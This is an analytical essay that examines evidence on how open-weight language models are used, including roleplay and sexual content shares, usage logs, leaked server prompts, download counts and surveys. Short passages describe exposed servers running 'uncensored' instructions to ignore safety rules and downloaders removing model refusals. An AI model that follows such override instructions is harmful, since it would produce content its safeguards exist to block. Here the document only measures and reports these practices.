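| 15% | 8% | The adult label is accurate, and open and closed models are alike |
| 27% | 14% | All adult-labelled roleplay went through open models |
| 38% | 20% | Equal to the highest estimate for programming |
| 50% | 26% | Well ahead of programming |
| 96% | 50% | Half of all open-model tokens |

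Sexual roleplay could easily have accounted for more tokens than programming on OpenRouter's open models. This would be the case if the classifier missed somewhat more than half of the sexual content, which is believable for one that reads only 4% of a prompt. Sexual content would make up most of the tokens only if nearly all roleplay were sexual, including the alternate-history games and the dungeon crawls, which is very hard to believe. The 52% figure supports the claim that open models are mostly used for pornography only under that assumption, shown in the last row of the table.

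Estimates of sexual use also depend on whether one counts whole stories or individual messages. If 20 messages in a 300-message story are explicit, the choice might change the estimate for that user by a factor of ten or more. The whole story seems more relevant to how a companion application affects its users. It isn't obvious which count is better for estimating how much use depends on a model writing sex scenes, because the user may have wanted mostly the other 280 messages but might also have left if the model had refused to write the 20.

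### Open models in 2026

OpenRouter has grown so much since the study that the 2025 figures are a poor guide to its traffic now. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports 210 trillion tokens for the week ending 22 November 2026, about twice the total in Aubakirova and colleagues' two years of data. Ten weeks earlier, the weekly total was 127 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

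Open models now handle most of this traffic. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a set of machine-written summaries of a Hugging Face announcement, puts their share of OpenRouter's tokens at 71.7%, up from 26.8% a year earlier. Machine-written summaries are a weak source for an exact number, but this one is close to the result of an independent calculation. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026, last revised in August), Tunguz found that open models had 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to named models.

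On 16 November, Hugging Face stopped using its own software to route its users' requests to hosted models and switched to OpenRouter's (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*). People who call a model through Hugging Face generally want an open one, so their requests will tend to raise the open share in OpenRouter's later figures, even if nobody changes which models they use.

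A few models dominate the totals. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, with data to 7 December 2026, puts a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first, with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week. That is more than twice the 33.8 trillion that the ten leading open families in the 2025 study together processed in thirteen months. Two versions of V4.1 Flash account for 62% of the tokens in the current top ten, while the two models from Anthropic and OpenAI account for 12%.

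Such figures can change sharply from week to week. On the same page, the leading model's total was down 28% from the week before, a fall of about 30 trillion tokens, and Tencent's Hy4 flash was down 65%. A fall that size in one model's traffic can change the mix of uses across the entire gateway even if most people use models the same way as before.

DeepSeek's lead in 2026 does not mean that roleplay now dominates OpenRouter, even though roleplay and entertainment made up two-thirds of DeepSeek's use there in 2025. People were using different DeepSeek models in 2025, and the share of that use that went to programming was already rising towards the end of the summer. DeepSeek has also since become popular on another gateway with very different users.

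That gateway belongs to Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. The gateway routes requests from finished applications to AI models, and Vercel presents its monthly figures as showing how businesses use AI. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June. Vercel then recorded 36% in July, and open models had a majority by August, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

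| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Kitson gives 13% rather than 11% for April, so Vercel may have revised its figures. The trend is clear either way and has continued. By mid-October the share had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

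In August, open models handled most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway (56%) but received only 14% of spending, because closed models cost nearly eight times as much per token on average. Anthropic alone received 64% of all spending that month. A business might send millions of routine requests to a cheap open model and keep an expensive closed one for the few that matter most.

These numbers favour the view of open models as working tools, but "business use" here means only that a business built the application. The person using it may be planning a holiday or flirting. Vercel found that DeepSeek's gains in July were concentrated in consumer-facing work. Its share of the tokens used by personal assistants more than tripled in a month, mostly by taking share from Google. Still, price probably attracted the many companies that moved to open models over a few months, since there is no sign of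 a sudden shift to erotica among them.

### A smaller share of a much larger total

Roleplay's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter has probably fallen well below 52%. Much of the growth in open-model traffic has come from Chinese models, where roleplay's share was already closer to a third in 2025. Automated agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and may send hundreds of requests for each instruction from a person, have also become much more common. The decline is inferred from the kinds of models and applications that have grown, because OpenRouter's main ranking counts tokens by model, and a model's name now indicates little about what it is used for.

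OpenRouter's lists of leading applications also hint at what people use the models for. In February 2026 OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, ranked first with 140 billion tokens, followed by the coding agent Kilo Code with 90.9 billion. Around March, however, Janitor AI, a site where people chat with fictional characters, topped OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*. By September the three agents featured on OpenRouter's home page were Replit, Hermes Agent and Kilo Code, two of which are for building software. The rankings include only applications that agree to public tracking, and OpenRouter may feature whichever agents it thinks will attract customers. But the rankings do show that a single roleplay site could still compete with the biggest coding tools in early 2026.

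Roleplay's share of open-model traffic can fall while roleplay use grows. The open families in the 2025 study's top ten processed 33.8 trillion tokens in thirteen months. If half of those came in the last ten weeks, which is a generous assumption, the weekly total would be 1.7 trillion, and roleplay at 52% would be about 0.9 trillion. In late November 2026, open models processed about 71.7% of 210 trillion weekly tokens, or around 150 trillion. Roleplay would have to be below 0.6% of that for people to be using fewer roleplay tokens on open models than a year earlier.

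Roleplay could have dropped from 52% to 5% of open-model tokens and still have grown more than eightfold. Coding agents would then be taking over as more people than ever used open models for roleplay, though some of the growth in roleplay might come from longer conversations rather than more people, and some from roleplayers who used to go elsewhere. If about 15% of roleplay were sexual, as in the earlier ratio, sexual roleplay would make up less than 1% of open-model tokens in this hypothetical case, but that would still be over a trillion tokens a week.

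The number of users is another reason to doubt that tokens measure what people do. In September 2026 OpenRouter advertised more than 300 trillion tokens a month and more than 10 million users. The same page gave a figure of 4.2 million users, apparently for people who reach it through applications. Even with the larger number, the average is about 30 million tokens per user per month, or a million a day. A million tokens is around 750,000 words, and hardly anybody reads or writes that much in a day. Most of the traffic must come from software that resends long histories, reads whole collections of files, or works through tasks unattended.

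Roleplayers can generate far more tokens than they read, but having to type each new message limits how many. An agent fixing a program overnight can keep generating tokens without waiting for anyone to type. As agents improve, roleplay's share of tokens will tend to shrink, even if every roleplayer keeps the same habits and thousands more join them.

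## What logged and leaked conversations show

OpenRouter's software labels a prompt by its first 1,000 characters, so the labels can't show how often an innocent story turns sexual later. Measuring that requires people or software to read the conversations themselves. Researchers have the text of millions of conversations, but most of it comes from closed services. For open models, they have mainly one large public collection from 2023 and the prompts that leaked from a few private servers in 2025.

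### A free demonstration site in 2023

The public collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, comes from a free website where people tried new models. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two they chose, or enter the Chatbot Arena, where two anonymous models answered the same prompt. The site's makers published regular leaderboards to keep people interested. Visitors accepted terms that allowed the release of their conversations. The five models with the most conversations (Vicuna, Koala, Alpaca, ChatGLM and Llama) all had downloadable weights.

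Vicuna was the most used model because it was the site's default, and one version of it handled nearly half of all the conversations. Most of its users therefore took the model the page offered rather than choosing an open model for its privacy or lack of filters. The makers say most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models.

The makers used software to sort the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters by similarity of meaning, and GPT-4 summarised 100 typical prompts from each. Five clusters concerned coding and software, and these held most of the questions. Three concerned unsafe topics. The makers warn that some clusters were full of near-identical prompts, which a script had probably submitted in bulk. They also dropped every prompt longer than 1,536 characters, or roughly 270 words. If a visitor began a story by pasting in a long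 description of a character and a setting, the analysis would have left out that message but kept shorter replies later in the story.

In a separate check, the makers ran every message through OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that scores text for sexual content, violence, harassment and other categories. It flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the total. Sexual content was the most common reason for a flag, with 33,968 conversations (3.4% of the total), compared with 21,167 for harassment.

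The true share was probably higher than 3.4%, because the tool misses some sexual content. It failed to flag, for example, a request for chapter ideas for an erotic story about two lovers. On a test of 110 messages that an earlier version had missed, the updated tool scored 0.36 out of 1. The test was deliberately hard, so its score can't be used to correct the 3.4%. But even if the tool caught only one sexual conversation in three, the true share would be about 10%, far lower than expected if sex were the main use.

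Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, counted messages instead of conversations in the English part of the collection. The moderation tool had flagged 2.58% of almost 1.5 million user messages as sexual. It had flagged 4.03% of opening messages for any reason, compared with 3.25% of later ones, so people on this site who wanted objectionable material mostly asked for it straight away. This is evidence against the idea that a lot of sexual content follows harmless openings, but it is weak because the average conversation had only two exchanges, too few for a story to drift into sexual content.

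In the same analysis, Zeng and colleagues compared 24 models by how often the tool flagged users' messages for harassment or hate. This label mostly caught requests for toxic text and rarely abuse of the model itself. The rate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models for opening messages, but only from 0.34% to 2.26% for later ones. Users write the opening message before the model has done anything, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between models comes from which users each one attracts.

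How permissive a model was seems to have mattered more than whether its weights were open. Across whole conversations, a small Llama 2 chat model, open but quick to refuse, had almost the same harassment rate as Anthropic's first Claude (0.56% and 0.54%). The highest rates belonged mostly to models with little safety training. The pattern has exceptions, and because it concerns offensive text in general, it may not hold for sexual content. Zeng and colleagues also caution against treating rates from a site where people test models as typical of ordinary use.

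### Fiction and heavy users in WildChat

WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's closed GPT models, which users reached for free through pages on Hugging Face. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing both WildChat and *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, notes that WildChat leans more towards creative writing.

InternetUA's news report *Вчені знайшли найдивнішого користувача ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study of more than 500,000 anonymised conversations with an older version of ChatGPT, a closed model. The conversations probably came from WildChat. Over a third of them involved writing fiction. Nearly half of the fiction requests were for fan fiction, and more than a quarter of the stories were openly sexual. Openly sexual stories therefore made up about 8% of all conversations (a third times a quarter), more than twice the flagged share on the demonstration site.

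According to InternetUA, 2% of users generated over 80% of this fiction, nearly 200 times as much per person as everyone else. The most prolific spent months generating stories about the pregnancies of characters from one video game. If those 2% of users wrote nothing but fiction, removing them would cut fiction's share of conversations from a third to about 9%, and sexual fiction's to perhaps 2%. One could therefore use the same logs to argue either that sexual stories are a substantial use or that hardly anybody writes them.

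The enlarged version of the collection, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared it with conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024, using a language model to label the subject of each one. These are some of the results for people who used each service on ten days or fewer:

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
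| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users did six times as much creative writing as Copilot's users. Copilot is attached to a search engine and people mostly used it to look things up, so it isn't a neutral baseline. But the gap is too large to treat WildChat as a sample of ordinary chatbot use, and Hicke and Tomlinson advise against doing so. They also found that much of the later data came from somebody sending huge numbers of prompts with identical wording, for jobs such as translation, rather than from conversations. They therefore used only conversations from before September 2024 for their main results.

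The enlarged version may have another gap. Hicke and Tomlinson set aside 677,000 conversations from shared or unusually busy internet addresses and kept about 2.5 million, so they started with about 3.2 million, well short of the 4.8 million in the dataset's name. The most likely explanation is that the openly available version leaves out conversations that automatic filters marked as toxic, many of which would be sexual. If so, nobody can use that version to measure how common sexual content was.

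Researchers who reuse these collections often remove such content on purpose. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyzes 100,000 conversations drawn from WildChat after those tagged as explicit or adversarial were removed. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) takes its list of topics from the 2023 demonstration site but drops sexual roleplay as unsuitable for its experiment. Both choices make sense for the studies, but someone who read only papers like these would think people use chatbots almost entirely for work and general questions.

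### Conversations people publish themselves

Many chat services let users create a public link to a conversation, and researchers have started to collect these links. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from five closed services. *sharetrawl* (2026), which builds on *ShareChat*, had reached 244,484 conversations by September 2026. Of these, 3,264 come from the chat services of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, whose makers also publish open-weight models.

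The labels in this collection are based on whole conversations, so they avoid the main weakness of OpenRouter's labels. A cheap model screens each conversation, and a stronger model scores those that look potentially harmful. This process flagged 1,921 of 243,997 conversations (0.8%) for sexual content. When the stronger model checked 2,000 conversations that the cheap model had passed as harmless, it flagged only one.

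Still, 0.8% is a poor estimate of how common sexual use is. People publish conversations they find funny, impressive or outrageous, and few would post a link to their own erotic roleplay. The labels also measure harm, so an ordinary love scene might not score highly enough to count. The services built on open-weight families did not stand out for harmful content in general. The software flagged 9.2% of conversations on Kimi, 8.7% on DeepSeek and 5.0% on Qwen, compared with 10.4% on Grok, 7.3% on Claude and 4.1% on ChatGPT. Most flags across the collection were for misinformation.

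### What people do on closed services

Companies that run closed models have far better data about their own users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest published study, used software to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT messages by topic. It found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. According to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study covered only consumer plans and no researcher read the messages.

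Roleplay and companionship make up a small share of ChatGPT use. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% concerned games and roleplay, which is ten million messages a day at a volume of 2.5 billion. Some stories that users would think of as roleplay may have been counted as writing. Even with those included, roleplay's share of ChatGPT messages would be far below the 52% of open-model tokens that went to roleplay on OpenRouter.

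Other evidence from closed services also suggests that social uses are a small fraction of the total. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's June 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude, among others, for this view. In the paper's own experiment with 625 active ChatGPT users, 84.4% said that productivity was their most frequent use. Those who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave them up for one day. The share of companion use may therefore be a bad guide to the social effects of chatbots, which can also arise when people ask a chatbot for help instead of asking a friend.

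More recent results also depend heavily on the categories used. OpenAI now publishes regularly updated statistics, called Signals, with data up to the third quarter of 2026. Using these statistics, Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is the largest category at 28.1%, while coding help is only 4.6%. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a panel of consenting Americans. It sorts them into 28 subjects, of which health was the largest, at about one conversation in ten.

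By contrast, an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to The New York Times puts life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of it about relationships and other personal problems. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report. Advice on these topics would then make up about 7% of conversations, well above the 1.9% for relationships and reflection in 2025. Use may have changed since then, but the 1.9% is also a share of messages rather than conversations, and the categories may differ. If a man asks how to reply to a date, one classifier might count that as relationship advice, while another might well label it practical guidance or writing. Under either label, he is asking for advice, which is different from using the chatbot as a romantic partner.

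None of these shares is a reliable estimate for open models, because ChatGPT's logs record what people do after the service has refused some requests and some of the people who made them have left. A low share of sexual roleplay in the logs could mean that few people want it, or that those who do have gone elsewhere.

The people who leave ChatGPT for open models could also be too few to change its statistics much, but still be a large group among the much smaller number of people who use open models. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when the 2025 study came out. If one in 250 of them left and took their roleplay to open models, that would be 2.8 million people. OpenRouter, for comparison, was advertising 10 million users in September 2026.

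How people use one company's models also depends on how they reach them. Studies of Claude's own service find little social use, but roleplay accounted for 10% of the tokens on Anthropic's models on OpenRouter in November 2025, according to Tunguz's table. Roleplay sites and other applications reach closed models through developer APIs, which studies of consumer chat leave out. Part of the gap arises because the studies count conversations and the table counts tokens, but the customers plainly differ as well.

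### What 117 exposed servers held

Very little text from people who run open models privately has become public. The best-known example comes from UpGuard, whose researchers were looking for security holes in llama.cpp, a free program for running models. A llama.cpp server left open to the internet may expose a debugging page that shows users' prompts. The program's documentation strongly advises against enabling that page in production.

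In March 2025 the researchers found about 400 open llama.cpp servers at any one time. They requested two pages from each, one for the model's settings and one for its prompts, and did not send any prompts of their own. On 117 servers they could read the prompts:

| What the server showed | Servers |
|---|---|
| A standard test question about the uncertainty principle in physics | 50 |
| No prompt at all | 44 |
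| Other material, such as quiz questions, public documents and analyses of software flaws | About 20 |
| A long erotic roleplay | 3 |

The three roleplay servers each ran a different model and had by far the longest prompts. The researchers thought these were the only servers that might be in regular use. WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) calls only two of the three overtly sexual, but UpGuard describes all three as erotic.

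Two of the three kept showing new prompts, so the researchers recorded both once a minute for 24 hours. After removing duplicates, they had 952 messages, about 40 an hour. They counted 108 scenarios by comparing the first 100 characters of each message, since an application resends the same opening every time. The longest scenario ran to 150 messages that day. Five scenarios involved sex with fictional children, some as young as seven.

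Three of the 117 servers, under 3%, may have had most of the sustained use, because most people who set up a server seem to try it once and leave it idle. If each of the 20 or so servers with other material handled ten prompts that day, the two roleplay servers would still account for more than 80% of the messages. Counting servers and counting messages would then lead to opposite conclusions about what people do with private models.

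But the researchers watched only those two servers for a whole day. For the others, they had little more than the latest prompt, and a server that sorted thousands of invoices overnight could have looked idle when they checked. A brief check is also more likely to catch roleplay than a quick question, because roleplay prompts are long and a session can last for hours.

Even if the 117 servers had been a random sample, they would be too few to show precisely how common erotic roleplay is. The share of such servers running it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. The estimate for servers in regular use is even less certain because it rests on three cases. If only half of all busy private servers hosted erotic roleplay, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three servers in a random sample did.

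The sample was also not random. It came only from badly secured llama.cpp servers, mostly run by hobbyists, so it was unlikely to include the business use that might rival roleplay. UpGuard found no corporate data in it. The hobbyists were not typical either, because llama.cpp servers were rare. About 20,000 servers running Ollama, a more popular program, were exposed at the time, but they did not leak their users' prompts in the same way.

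It isn't clear how many people wrote the 952 messages. According to WIRED, the prompts were in English, Russian, French, German and Spanish, so a single author is unlikely. Each of the models had at least 70 billion parameters. Even compressed to four bits, each would need around 35 gigabytes of memory, more than most gaming graphics cards have, which might point to a small service with several customers. UpGuard's head of research, Greg Pollock, thought individuals were more likely than companies, though he saw signs that the same characters had appeared on companion websites. Anyone who finds an open server can send it prompts, so some of the roleplayers may have been strangers using somebody else's machine for free.

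For the same reason, the five scenarios about children can't be used to estimate a rate. One person could have written all five. They do show that some people use open models for this purpose on machines where no company checks the requests, and that it took only two servers and one day to find examples.

### A larger scan without the prompts

A later survey covered far more servers but revealed much less about what people did with them. The security firms SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for exposed Ollama servers over 293 days and published the results in January 2026. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so each owner, or whoever set up the machine for them, had changed a setting to open it to the network.

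Most of the servers were as quiet as UpGuard's. More than a third appeared in only one observation, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Machines on home and telephone-company networks stored more models on average than others but were less often running one, so their owners seem to collect models and try them out occasionally. About 5,000 capable servers were online 87% of the time, and any large amount of real work or roleplay probably happens on those.

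Some of the findings fit the view that people use open models for practical work. Just over 48% of the servers reported that they could call tools, which means the model can have other software run a program, search files or fetch data. People who only want the model to write love scenes have little need for this. However, many general-purpose models have this ability built in, so a server may report it even if its owner has never connected the model to anything. SentinelLABS treats the figure as a sign that people are building models into larger systems. That may be true of some servers, but the figure only measures what they could do.

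The scan also found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with a standard "uncensored" instruction to ignore the model's safety rules. The researchers call this a lower bound because they could see only some of the instructions and searched for standard wording. The count also misses people who run uncensored models, which have already been modified not to refuse and so don't need the instruction. The real number of servers set up to avoid refusals could therefore be many times higher, but it can't be estimated from the scan.

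Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports that researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions for how a model should behave, for roughly a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of these could enable harmful activity, including hacking, harassment, fraud, theft of personal data, violent content and, in some cases, sexual material about children.

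If the hidden instructions were like the visible ones, around one exposed model in 13 would be set up in a way that could enable harm. But the two may well differ, because somebody running a fraud has more reason than most to hide the instructions, and somebody careful enough to hide them has probably closed the server too. "Could enable" is also a loose standard, which might cover a security teacher's instructions for explaining how attacks work or a novelist's for writing violent scenes. The estimate can also miss harmful use, since a criminal can type a harmful request into a model that has no special instructions.

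Some requests may also come from attackers, who can run work on an exposed server while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS considers this one of the main dangers, especially when attackers use the servers to produce spam and phishing messages in bulk. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that people were clearly using this spare capacity for many things, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". The scan can't show how much of the use was legitimate and how much was criminal, because it recorded only models, settings and some instructions.

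## What download counts and surveys show

UpGuard could read prompts on only 117 private servers. Hugging Face's download records cover far more people, including many who then run a model where nobody else can see their prompts. But the records show only that somebody downloaded a file. People can report in surveys what they do with a model, though the largest surveys are of programmers and cover programming.

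### How the hub counts

Hugging Face's download counts measure requests for particular files, not the number of people downloading. For most models the file is config.json, a short description of the model that programs read before loading the weights. Compressed models usually come as GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp uses. Hugging Face counts each GGUF file separately, so someone who downloads all ten compressed versions on a model's page adds ten downloads to the count. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that the figures it gives to publishers are "not deduplicated by user".

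Four of the nine researchers behind *Economies of Open Intelligence* worked at Hugging Face, and the team could use the company's internal logs to count at most one download per user per day. The table applies both rules to some invented cases.

| What happens | Public count | Longpre and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|
| A test system fetches a model 100 times a day for a year | 36,500 | 365 |
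| Someone copies a page with ten compressed versions | 10 | 1 |
| A hobbyist downloads one compressed file and uses it every day for a year | 1 | 1 |
| A company downloads a model once and serves a million customers | 1 | 1 |
| A roleplayer reaches a model through a gateway | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows the case where the hub recognises the test system as a single user. Even then, the system accounts for 365 times as many downloads as the hobbyist.

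Compressed copies also complicate download counts, because each download is credited to whoever posted the copy. Someone who runs a Qwen model at home may add to lmstudio-community's total instead of Alibaba's. Three such repackagers together received over 22% of downloads of recent models, so Longpre and colleagues repeated some of their analyses with each download credited to the original model's maker.

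The public counters also have faults. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* explains that a model without a recognised file can show no downloads even if people are downloading its weights. In another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users found that all-time totals had fallen from one day to the next. Outsiders can't tell whether these drops were corrections or bugs.

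### Which models people download

Longpre and colleagues covered 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half the models on the hub but only 2.4% of the downloads. Annotators then recorded what 2,875 of the most popular models do.

Download totals for open-weight models mostly count models that don't write text. In 2025, text generators made up 20.3% of downloads, slightly less than image generators (23.0%) or models that classify text or turn it into numbers for search (22.9%). The median downloaded model had 406 million parameters, which is very small for a chatbot, while a few very large models raised the mean to 20.8 billion.

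Models made by companies fell from 69% of downloads in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while models made by individuals with no listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Much of this shift began with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, for which thousands of people made add-ons that imitate particular artistic styles, so the shift is weak evidence of what people do with language models.

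*The ATOM Report* is more useful here because Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and search models. The roughly 1,500 language models they cover were downloaded over three billion times between November 2023 and March 2026. That is more than Longpre and colleagues found for 851,000 models of every kind, probably in large part because Lambert and Brand start from the public counts, which go up by one with every request. Their later end date must also account for some of the difference.

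Models with seven to nine billion parameters received a third of these downloads, the most of any size class. Alibaba's Qwen family led with 942 million downloads by March 2026, compared with 476 million for Meta's Llama family. Qwen's lead comes from its small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA and three Chinese companies combined.

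Qwen has also become the usual starting point for people who alter models. It was the base for 1% of new derived models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Mistral had led with 57% before Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. People who fine-tune models evidently switch to a new base within months, so a safeguard built into one family might soon cover only a small part of the models they make.

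Some of the recorded growth in downloads may come from a change in method. Lambert and Brand's regional series rose from 339 million downloads to 2.04 billion in the year to March 2026. They removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025, but added unfiltered numbers from August. Chinese models overtook American ones almost exactly when the filtering stopped. The Chinese lead is probably real, though its size is less certain. China also leads in Longpre and colleagues' deduplicated counts, by 17.1% to 15.8% for models less than a year old.

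Lambert and Brand argue that downloads agree well with other measures of use. They do agree on the broad shift from American to Chinese models, but downloads and token counts can differ widely for individual makers. Llama had the second most downloads of any family, yet its share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, counting only each month's ten leading open models, fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. A model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi rose from zero to 27% of those tokens within about a month of its release in December 2025, without a matching rise in downloads. DeepSeek had roughly a seventh of Qwen's downloads but 31% of the tokens in January 2026.

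DeepSeek's case is the easiest to explain. Its best-known models are very large, and it accounts for 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters. Hardly anyone can run a model that size at home, so a download is more likely to come from a hosting provider that will serve it to many customers. A download of a tiny Qwen model may well come from a nightly software test. Downloads therefore tend to overstate the use of small models and understate the use of large ones, and no single correction would fix both errors.

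### Signs of purpose on the hub

Occasionally a model's name suggests why people download it. DeepSeek OCR, which turns pictures of documents into text, had 21.4 million downloads in its first six months. The most downloaded model on Lambert and Brand's lists, with 207 million by May 2026, is a two-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images as well as text. People could use it for roleplay, but it would be an odd first choice. No roleplay model appears on the lists, but they cover the makers' main releases and not the versions that hobbyists fine-tune, so this doesn't show that roleplay models are rarely downloaded.

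OpenAI's gpt-oss offers a somewhat better test. If Goedecke was right about its filtered training data, it has little to offer people who want erotica, so it should have had few downloads if erotica were the main reason people download open models. Lambert and Brand found that gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads a week after release as the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age, and 20 times as many after six months. By May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as the next model in its class, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b led its own class with 68.3 million.

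So there is a lot of demand for open models that nobody would pick for their erotic writing. Automated downloads inflate these numbers, OpenAI's name must have attracted many people who only wanted to try the models, and some downloaders were trying to remove the refusals. But curiosity alone probably wouldn't keep a score up for six months. This is evidence against the broad version of the claim about sexual demand, though not against Goedecke's own, narrower claim about why people fine-tune small models.

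People who upload fine-tuned models to the hub can describe what a model is for on its model card, the page of documentation that goes with it, and can add tags. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) searched the cards, tags and linked papers of models on the hub as of May 2026 for mentions of programming tasks. Debugging, logging and coding made up almost 90% of the mentions. These words appear in all sorts of documentation, which may be why the study counted a model as a coding model only if it had the tag "code". Many cards were also nearly identical, because people copy the original maker's text when they post an altered version. The study looked only for software tasks, so it can't show how common coding is compared with roleplay.

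The discussion pages attached to each model show little more about what people use it for. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) sorted users' comments there by topic. The most common practical topics were how to call a model from a program (61 mentions), how to deploy it (60) and how to fine-tune it (49). People ask for help when something breaks, and the error messages are the same whether they are fine-tuning a model on love scenes or legal contracts.

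Neither study sorts the popular fine-tuned models by use, such as roleplay, coding, medicine or translation. Such a count is possible, but it would depend on how uploaders describe their models. In Longpre and colleagues' data for 2025, 31% of downloads were of models with no documented licence, and stating a licence is much easier than describing honestly what a model is for. An uploader might also write "creative writing" where "erotica" would be more accurate.

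A census would miss the fine-tuned models that companies keep private, and these now process a lot of text. Lambert (2026) reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, announced in autumn 2026 that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models. That is more than the entire traffic of OpenRouter, the gateway behind the best-known figures on roleplay, which was about 30 trillion tokens a day in late November.

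Some of Fireworks' customers may run companion applications, and a company's announcement is a form of advertising. Lambert himself calls all the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". But with paying customers on this scale, it is hard to infer the purpose of fine-tuning from what hobbyists post. Goedecke could still be right if we count the people who fine-tune, or the models they make, rather than tokens, because a few large customers can account for most of the tokens.

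### What developers report

Surveys can count people rather than tokens. The largest come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its *Developer Survey 2025* had about 49,000 respondents, and its *Developer Survey 2026* had 30,903 from 169 countries. SlashData's May 2026 survey with Mozilla was much smaller but included questions specifically about open models.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
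|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 3,758 developers who build or use AI agents | Which tools they had used to run agents | Ollama 51%, OpenRouter 13% |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 16,474 developers | Which models they would like to use for development work | OpenAI's GPT 51%, DeepSeek's reasoning models 17%, Llama 13%, Mistral 8%, Qwen 4% |
| SlashData and Mozilla, 2026 | 1,494 developers adding AI to applications | Which kinds of model they use | Both 50%, only open 29%, only closed 21% |
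| Stack Overflow, 2026 | Developers | Which companies' models they use | Anthropic and OpenAI about level, Google a distant third |

Ollama's 51% is a share of the respondents who work with agents, because only they answered the question. They were 7.7% of all respondents, so the 51% doesn't show that half of all developers run models on their own machines. It represents about 1,900 people, or 4% of everyone who took the survey. Local use is probably higher than 4%, since plenty of people run Ollama without building agents.

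The second question measures what developers want to use. Only 4% wanted to use Qwen, compared with 13% for Llama, in the year Qwen overtook Llama in downloads. Programmers in China may be less likely to answer an English-language survey, and respondents may not think of a small model that runs inside an automated system. The question also covers only development work.

In SlashData's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but using a model can mean just trying it out. Among users of each type, 51% ran open models in a finished product and 63% ran closed ones. That is about 40% of the whole sample for open models and 45% for closed, so closed models were more common in finished products.

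The gap is wider at large companies. At firms with more than a thousand employees, 73% of professional developers who used closed models had them in production, compared with 54% at small firms. For open models, the figure was between 53% and 57% at firms of every size. When Mozilla asked about obstacles, 27% named the cost of infrastructure and 26% named security, privacy or compliance, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. The 26% figure casts some doubt on the view that businesses choose open models for privacy, since a business that keeps its data in-house also has to secure it.

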